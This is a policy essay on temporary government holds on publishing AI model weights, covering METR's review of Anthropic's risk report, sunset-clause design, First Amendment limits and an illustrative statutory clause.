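METR had much better access for a second assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*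 (2026).

With the extra access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

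A difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to settle anything. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If Heron came this close to a release threshold, the decision would depend on who got the benefit of the doubt, and a developer reviewing itself would probably give it to itself.

The public couldn't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. A reviewer of Heron would face a similar conflict, because the evidence that best explained a hold could also help attackers.

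Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

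METR's criticisms count against the idea that it will simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR could disagree with Anthropic in public but couldn't have stopped a release. A reviewer of Heron would need access that the developer couldn't withdraw, and somebody with legal power would have to act on the findings.

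### Do holds protect big companies and delay defenders?

Critics argue that holds protect large companies. A company with its own servers can sell hosted access to its model during a hold, but a small developer that relies on others to run its model may earn nothing until it publishes. Reviews also tend to cost about the same whoever pays, so a $2 million review would hardly matter to OpenAI but could be unaffordable for a university.

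Large companies may also get to see the rules first. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its August framework to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the government to publish it. The framework exempts open models, which gave the White House some reason not to consult their developers, but that exemption does not cover small developers of closed models.

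This objection is strongest if every developer faces the same costs and only some know the rules. It is much weaker if the authority publishes its tests, pays for them and reviews only models with dangerous capabilities. Most small developers would then never face a hold. A hold on a leading open-weight model would still benefit the companies selling closed alternatives, so the authority should expect some of them to support it.

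A hold could also delay defenders more than attackers if, as in Commey's baseline, attackers find substitutes faster. Attackers can, for example, buy access through intermediaries or train a model on another model's answers, which a hospital's security team usually can't or won't do.

Publishing can then favour defenders even if the model is more useful to attackers. At Commey's baseline rates, publishing adds more to defenders' abilities than to skilled attackers' after a year unless the model is at least 28 percent more useful to the attackers. If attackers need only five months on average to find a substitute and defenders still need about 17, publishing favours defenders unless the model is more than five times as useful to attackers. These figures leave out amateur criminals, who might gain the most from publication.

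Giving defenders hosted access during the hold removes much of this objection, provided the programme reaches more than a few large companies (including, for example, the volunteers who maintain widely used software) and the model's filters allow legitimate security work. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 initially failed on this point because defenders lost access to the hosted models too. If an authority can't offer defenders access and expects attackers to find substitutes soon, it has a weak case for withholding a model over its hacking ability.

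### Which failures matter most?

In both tables, 1 marks the most likely or most damaging failure. The rankings assume that Heron could do serious harm and that an authority reviews its decisions every few months.

| Failure of a hold | Likelihood | Damage | Basis for the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival or foreign release overtakes it | 1 | 5 | Measured lags of a few months in hacking |
| Officials renew it without a real review | 2 | 6 | Long records of emergency powers |
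| The evidence is missing or one-sided | 3 | 3 | Late drug studies and METR's reviews |
| Somebody uses the deadline as leverage | 4 | 7 | Tax renewals and the June 2026 order |
| Small increases make release look harmless | 5 | 4 | Judgement |
| The developer publishes before the hold begins | 6 | 2 | Judgement |
| The hold continues after its end date | 7 | 8 | Judgement |
| The hold lapses through deadlock | 8 | 1 | Judgement, from a few lapsed laws |

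Deadlock ranks last for likelihood because an agency can usually decide more easily than a divided legislature, but it would move up several places if Congress had to approve each renewal. It ranks first for damage because it could lead to the release of a model that the authority still considered dangerous.

| Failure of a release permission | Likelihood | Damage | Basis for the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
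| The developer uses it on the first day | 1 | 2 | Commercial incentives |
| The evidence is missing or one-sided | 2 | 1 | Late drug studies and METR's reviews |
| Small increases add up across permissions | 3 | 4 | Judgement |
| Somebody uses the decision as leverage | 4 | 7 | Judgement |
| Developers publish before they need permission | 5 | 3 | Judgement |
| An unused permission continues after its end date | 6 | 5 | Pesticide approvals and water permits |
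| Officials renew an unused permission without a real review | 7 | 6 | Judgement |
| An unused permission lapses through deadlock | 8 | 8 | Judgement |

Bad evidence is the most damaging failure because it can lead the authority to approve a dangerous model. Publishing the weights on the first day does little harm if the approval was right, but it removes any chance to correct a wrong one. Careless renewals are fairly unlikely, but only because few developers would leave a permission unused long enough to need renewing.

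All the damage rankings are judgements, in which failures that could make a dangerous model public rank above those that keep a safe one private. Someone who thought Heron posed little danger, or that hospitals and researchers badly needed it, could reasonably put careless renewal at the top of the first table. The likelihoods near the top have better support, but the lags were measured for hacking, and a hold based on biological risk might last much longer before a rival overtook it.

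The failures also affect one another. More frequent reviews would limit the harm from a careless renewal but create more dates on which a deadlock could lead to Heron's release.

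## How would a sunset clause for model weights have to be written?

Drafters of a sunset clause for model weights have to decide early what happens if a date passes without a decision. In the United States, free-speech law may also limit how long officials can block a model's release without a judge's approval.

### What should end, and after how long?

A hold on release should name one model, such as the hypothetical Heron, and cover every version derived from it. Otherwise the developer could train Heron for one more day, rename it and publish it. An unused release permission should cover only the exact version the testers examined.

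The clause should also stop officials from prolonging an expired hold under another law, much as President Trump replaced his 150-day tariff.

Three months is a reasonable length for a hold based on hacking ability, because open-weight models catch up quickly. A limit on the number of renewals is harder to justify. It would stop officials from renewing the hold for decades, but it would also force them to release a model even if it was still dangerous. For hacking, a maximum of a year might do little harm, because equally capable models would probably be public by then. The same maximum would be riskier for biology. In July 2026 Anthropic argued that a capable model might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defences would take years to build even in the best case. One compromise is to allow further renewals after a year but require stronger proof of danger each time.

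### What if the authority is late?

| | It lapses by default | It continues by default |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on Heron | The developer may publish, and nobody can reverse that. | Users keep waiting, and the authority has little reason to hurry. |
| Unused permission to publish Heron | The developer waits and tests the model again. | The developer may publish on the strength of old tests, and nobody can reverse that. |

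A permission to release a model's weights should lapse automatically. If the authority is slow to consider a new application, the developer loses sales and users have to wait, but the weights stay private. Officials could, however, refuse a model just by never answering, so the developer needs a deadline for the authority's answer and a right to go to court if the authority misses it.

A hold should continue past a missed review date, but not for long. Suppose keeping Heron private costs society $1.25 million a month if the model is safe, and publishing it would do $200 million of damage if it isn't. If the authority is three months late but then decides correctly, continuing the hold costs $3.75 million if Heron is safe, so letting it lapse would be better only if the chance that Heron is dangerous were below about 2 percent. If the authority is two years late, that cost rises to $30 million,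 and a lapse is better whenever the chance of danger is below 13 percent.

A single fixed extension of, say, 30 days would make accidental release less likely. Suppose the authority must decide four times a year and has a 5 percent chance of missing each date. If the hold lapsed as soon as a date was missed, the chance of an accidental release within a year would be about 19 percent. If the authority had 30 days to correct each miss and failed to do so one time in ten, the chance would fall to about 2 percent.

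The authority could still neglect Heron twice, leaving the developer free to publish a dangerous model. A drafter could remove this risk by letting the hold continue until somebody decides, as happens with American water permits, but then the authority could block release for years by doing nothing. Handing a late decision to a judge is safer than either option because both institutions would have to fail before the hold ended without a decision.

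### Events that should reopen a decision

Commey names four events that should each trigger a review before the next generation of models arrives, though not all of them favour release. They are new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people have removed safeguards, and failure to deploy promised protections.

New foreign weights usually weaken the case for a hold, because attackers may no longer need Heron. Lower running costs can weaken or strengthen that case. If foreign models become cheaper to run, more attackers can use them instead of Heron. If Heron itself becomes cheaper to run, more people could misuse it after publication, so the authority should reconsider any unused permission. Costs already vary widely between models. Commey cites UK AI Security Institute estimates that one long attack on a simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2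 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Evidence that people have removed safeguards matters most for a decision to permit release. Outsiders cannot remove Heron's safeguards while its weights are private, but someone might defeat the same safeguards on a similar public model.

The fourth event, a missed milestone, is the most awkward. Commey wants a head start for defenders to depend on concrete results, such as tested patches and protection for widely used open-source software. But if the hold lasted until defenders were ready, a slow software company could delay Heron indefinitely. A missed milestone should therefore lead to a review, in which the authority asks whether more time would help.

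The clause needs to define these events with numbers, because "a large fall in cost" could mean 20 percent or 90 percent. The clause should also let outsiders report an event. Under the EU's AI Act, only the developer can ask for reassessment of its model's classification, and a developer has no reason to report that its model has become more dangerous.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech in advance. If model weights are speech, a government hold on publishing them is a prior restraint.

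The argument began with encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence. A federal appeals court ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts have followed much of the opinion's reasoning.

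Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers that mainly control what a machine does. Rozenshtein answers the possible objection that weights are scientific data by arguing that people chiefly use them to run a model, not to describe the world.

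Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, defends AI in *AI + 1A* (2026) by arguing that Americans have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. He cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. He also compares a company that chooses training data and sets a model's guardrails to a newspaper editor.

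Barthold writes about a model's outputs, but a developer could extend his argument to its weights. Training turns the company's choices into weights, and people can't read Heron's answers if they can't run Heron. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and treats language models themselves as "pure speech".

Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights. He accepts that restricting weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model, but points out that most people use AI through hosted services, so a hold that leaves hosted access open is easier to defend. By the same reasoning, the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was harder to defend than a hold on weights would have been, because it also cut users off from the models' answers. Researchers who need the weights for their work would still have a complaint, because hosted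 access isn't enough for them.

No court has settled the question. Before the NTIA published its 2024 report, CDT (2024), a digital rights group, warned the agency that policy on open models might need tailoring to the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), also sent to the NTIA before the report, argued that the amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models.

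If weights are speech, the government can still restrict them, but it must justify the restriction, and the justification must be stronger if a court thinks the rule targets a message. Such a rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules pass that test. Other rules have to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defended SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, arguing that it regulated what models do rather than what they express. The essay suggests that such a law should pass the easier First Amendment test unless officials abuse it, for example by rejecting developers' safety certificates unread or deliberately setting standards nobody could meet.

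Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are less sure which legal test would apply. Testers judge a language model largely by the text it produces, so a court could decide that a safety test targets content. Mark and Scher think a hold could survive even then. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned with AI safety and favour restricting dangerous models, but they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect AI strongly. This fits Vagle's advice to build in First Amendment safeguards regardless.

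### What Freedman v. Maryland would require

Those safeguards come largely from Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 Supreme Court case. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

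The Court left Maryland free to review films in advance but objected to its procedure. If the board refused a film, the cinema had to go to court and prove the board wrong, and no rule required the board or the judges to act quickly. In one earlier case, the first court ruling took four months and the final one took six. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or ask a court to stop it, and the court must then decide promptly.

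In a 1971 case about photographs that customs officers had seized as obscene, the Court read the law as giving the government 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to finish it.

Mark and Scher list four requirements for a licensing system that restricts speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. The main exception they explain is that a content-neutral rule regulating only the time, place or manner of speech doesn't need all these procedures. The Supreme Court applied that exception in 2002 to Chicago's permits for large events in city parks.

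The Court also relaxed the burden on the government in 1990, when it didn't require Dallas to go to court before refusing licences to sexually oriented businesses. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned partly that such businesses have every incentive to challenge a refusal. A company with a valuable model has the same incentive, though a university laboratory with no money for lawyers has less.

If weights aren't speech, or the exception applies, Congress can choose whether to give a hold an end date. If weights are speech and a court thinks the hold targets content, officials must decide quickly and get a judge's agreement. An order that lasts "until further notice", as the June order did, would then probably be unconstitutional. Since nobody knows how the courts will rule, a careful drafter would include the time limits anyway.

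Under the Freedman rules, a censor who misses the deadline can't keep a film off the screen by staying silent. This can conflict with the safest default, because a hold that continues until somebody decides would be the hardest kind to defend. A single short extension with a fixed end, while a judge is already considering the case, would be much easier to defend.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it?

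Congress would first have to create the power to restrict the publication of model weights. According to Mark and Scher, no existing US agency clearly has that authority, and the Supreme Court now expects Congress to authorise such major policies explicitly. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also thinks the Court's recent rulings have left the federal government few ways to regulate open-weight AI.

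Congress should also put the time limits in the law. If an agency had to write them, the White House could take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public would usually have 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review could take another 90. These steps could take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Open-weight models could close the measured gap in hacking ability before the agency finished. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from the White House reviews.

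The official who imposed a hold shouldn't be able to renew it alone. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants the executive branch to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosures, court review and perhaps a congressional override. An override would be weaker than it sounds. Under the Chadha ruling, Congress can end such an order only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A judge can end a hold without either. Judges know little about AI, but they can appoint technical experts.

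People disagree most about the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes releasing models in tiers and opening a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. In practice, the developer would have to supply most of that evidence. The paper warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

More than 200 companies and organisations took nearly the opposite view in an open letter of 24 July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a harm counts as demonstrated only after someone has suffered it, no hold on an unpublished model could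 meet that standard. If a test on private weights can demonstrate a harm, the letter is compatible with a short hold.

Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported criticism that strict scrutiny of open models would protect companies selling closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was one of the critics. OpenAI then signed the letter, but Anthropic didn't. Anthropic said it agreed with much of the letter and had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

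Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release, with weaker models exempt. It says tests should show whether open models pose more risk, instead of officials deciding that in advance. It also thinks testing would have to be global and include China. Anthropic doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, or when its developer could try again, and a sunset clause would have to specify both.

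These positions are easier to reconcile if the clause requires one party to supply the evidence and the other to persuade the judge. The developer should have to give testers full access to Heron, because only it can. The authority should then have to show that the results justify a hold. A developer that refused access couldn't complain that the evidence was thin, and an authority with only a vague worry would lose.

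The standards and reasons should be public. One of Conner's open questions about the White House framework is who has seen it. Londono (2026) warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June order "entirely arbitrary".

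Commey's proposed release memorandum is a good starting point for what to publish. It would state the period the decision covers, which groups it affects, how likely each group is to get a similar capability with and without a release, the evidence behind those estimates, and what would reopen the decision. Instructions for an attack should stay secret, but the judge must see them.

### An illustrative clause

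The text below is an illustration, not a proposal by any government or organisation. It assumes that Congress has created an authority and set danger thresholds for that authority to apply.

1. **Hold.** The authority may forbid a developer to publish the weights of a named model, and of versions derived from it, for 90 days if the model crosses a published threshold. Hosted access may continue.
2. **Court.** Within 14 days the authority must ask a federal court to confirm the hold. It must prove that publication would probably cause serious harm beyond what public models already make possible. The court must rule within 60 days of the request, and the hold ends if the authority loses.
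3. **Evidence.** The developer must give the authority's testers full access to the weights. The authority pays for the tests. At least 60 days before a hold expires, it must tell the developer in writing what the developer still has to supply.
4. **Renewal.** The court may renew the hold for 90 days at a time if the authority presents new test results. After three renewals, the authority must meet a higher standard of proof.
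5. **Missed date.** If the court has not ruled on renewal by the expiry date, the hold continues for 30 days and then ends. This may happen only once. If the developer caused the delay by withholding something the authority had requested under paragraph 3, the hold instead continues until 90 days after the developer supplies it.
6. **Early review.** The authority must review a hold or an unused permission within 30 days of credible evidence of any of Commey's four events. If it misses this deadline, a hold runs to its normal expiry date and an unused permission is suspended.
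7. **Permission.** A permission to publish lapses after 90 days if the developer has not used it, even if a new application is pending. The authority must approve a new application within 30 days or impose a hold under paragraph 1.
8. **Publication of reasons.** The authority must publish its reasons, a summary of the test results, the added and total risk, and the next expiry date. It may keep details that would help an attacker secret from the public, but not from the court.
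9. **Other laws.** No official may use another law to prolong an expired hold on the same evidence.
10. **Later findings.** If a published model proves more dangerous than the tests suggested, the authority must warn defenders and companies that host the model, and suspend every unused permission that relied on the same tests.

The 14-day and 60-day periods in paragraph 2 come from the customs case. Paragraph 7 can still lead to a release by neglect if the authority fails to act within 30 days and a court then orders it to approve the application. But that risk is hard to avoid if the law also has to stop officials from blocking a model by ignoring its developer.

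### Day 40: an equal foreign model appears

Suppose a company abroad publishes a model that matches Heron on a hacking benchmark on day 40. The authority then has until day 70 to review the hold, and by that date it should have tested both models on the same dangerous tasks and compared what they cost to run. If the foreign model needs 64 specialised chips and Heron runs on a laptop, an amateur criminal could not use the foreign model in place of Heron, and the hold may still be worth keeping.

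If the two really are equal, the authority should end the hold by day 70. That is only 20 days before a 90-day hold would expire anyway, so the trigger adds little. With the same trigger, a one-year hold could end almost ten months early. The short term also makes a missed review fairly harmless, because the authority would need a judge's approval to renew the hold after the remaining 20 days.

American courts have dealt with a similar situation. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Mark and Scher recount that the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. By then the order had lasted about six months, and silencing the magazine no longer protected the secret.

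### Day 180: the evidence is missing

The court renewed the hold on day 90, so it next expires on day 180. Suppose the authority has no new test results by then, and the court hasn't ruled on another renewal.

What happens next depends on who caused the gap. If the authority asked in writing for full access to the weights by day 120 and the developer refused, the hold continues until 90 days after the developer provides it, so the developer can't get Heron released by obstructing the tests. The written request makes it easy to establish who caused the delay, which the European Commission never established for glyphosate.

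If the authority ran out of money or testers, it has until day 210 to finish the work and persuade the judge. The clause is weakest after that day, because the developer may then publish Heron, possibly without the tests that would have shown it was dangerous. Letting the hold run on would avoid that danger but reward the authority for its neglect, and might be unconstitutional. A better protection is to fund the tests before the hold begins. Congress could also let the judge order an outside laboratory to do them during the extra 30 days, though some tests would take longer than that.

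### After publication: a grave finding

Suppose the authority ends the hold on day 180 and the developer publishes Heron the next day. On day 250, researchers discover that Heron can help design a dangerous virus, a capability the earlier tests missed.

No clause can put Heron back under a hold. The authority could seek a ban on hosting the model, but people who already have copies could keep using them. A new order against the developer would restrain only the developer, which no longer controls those copies.

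Paragraph 10 is more useful for other models. If the tests missed this ability in Heron, they may have missed it in every model that passed them, and some of those models may still be private. Suspending their unused permissions would mean a new round of tests for each developer and perhaps a delay of a few weeks. The developer of Heron 2 would also have to wait. If Heron 2 includes a correction, the authority should test it first, because some of Heron's users would install it.

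The authority would have to publish its reasons for the suspensions without explaining how to make the virus. Before announcing anything, it should warn companies that make DNA to order, so they can start screening for the relevant sequences.
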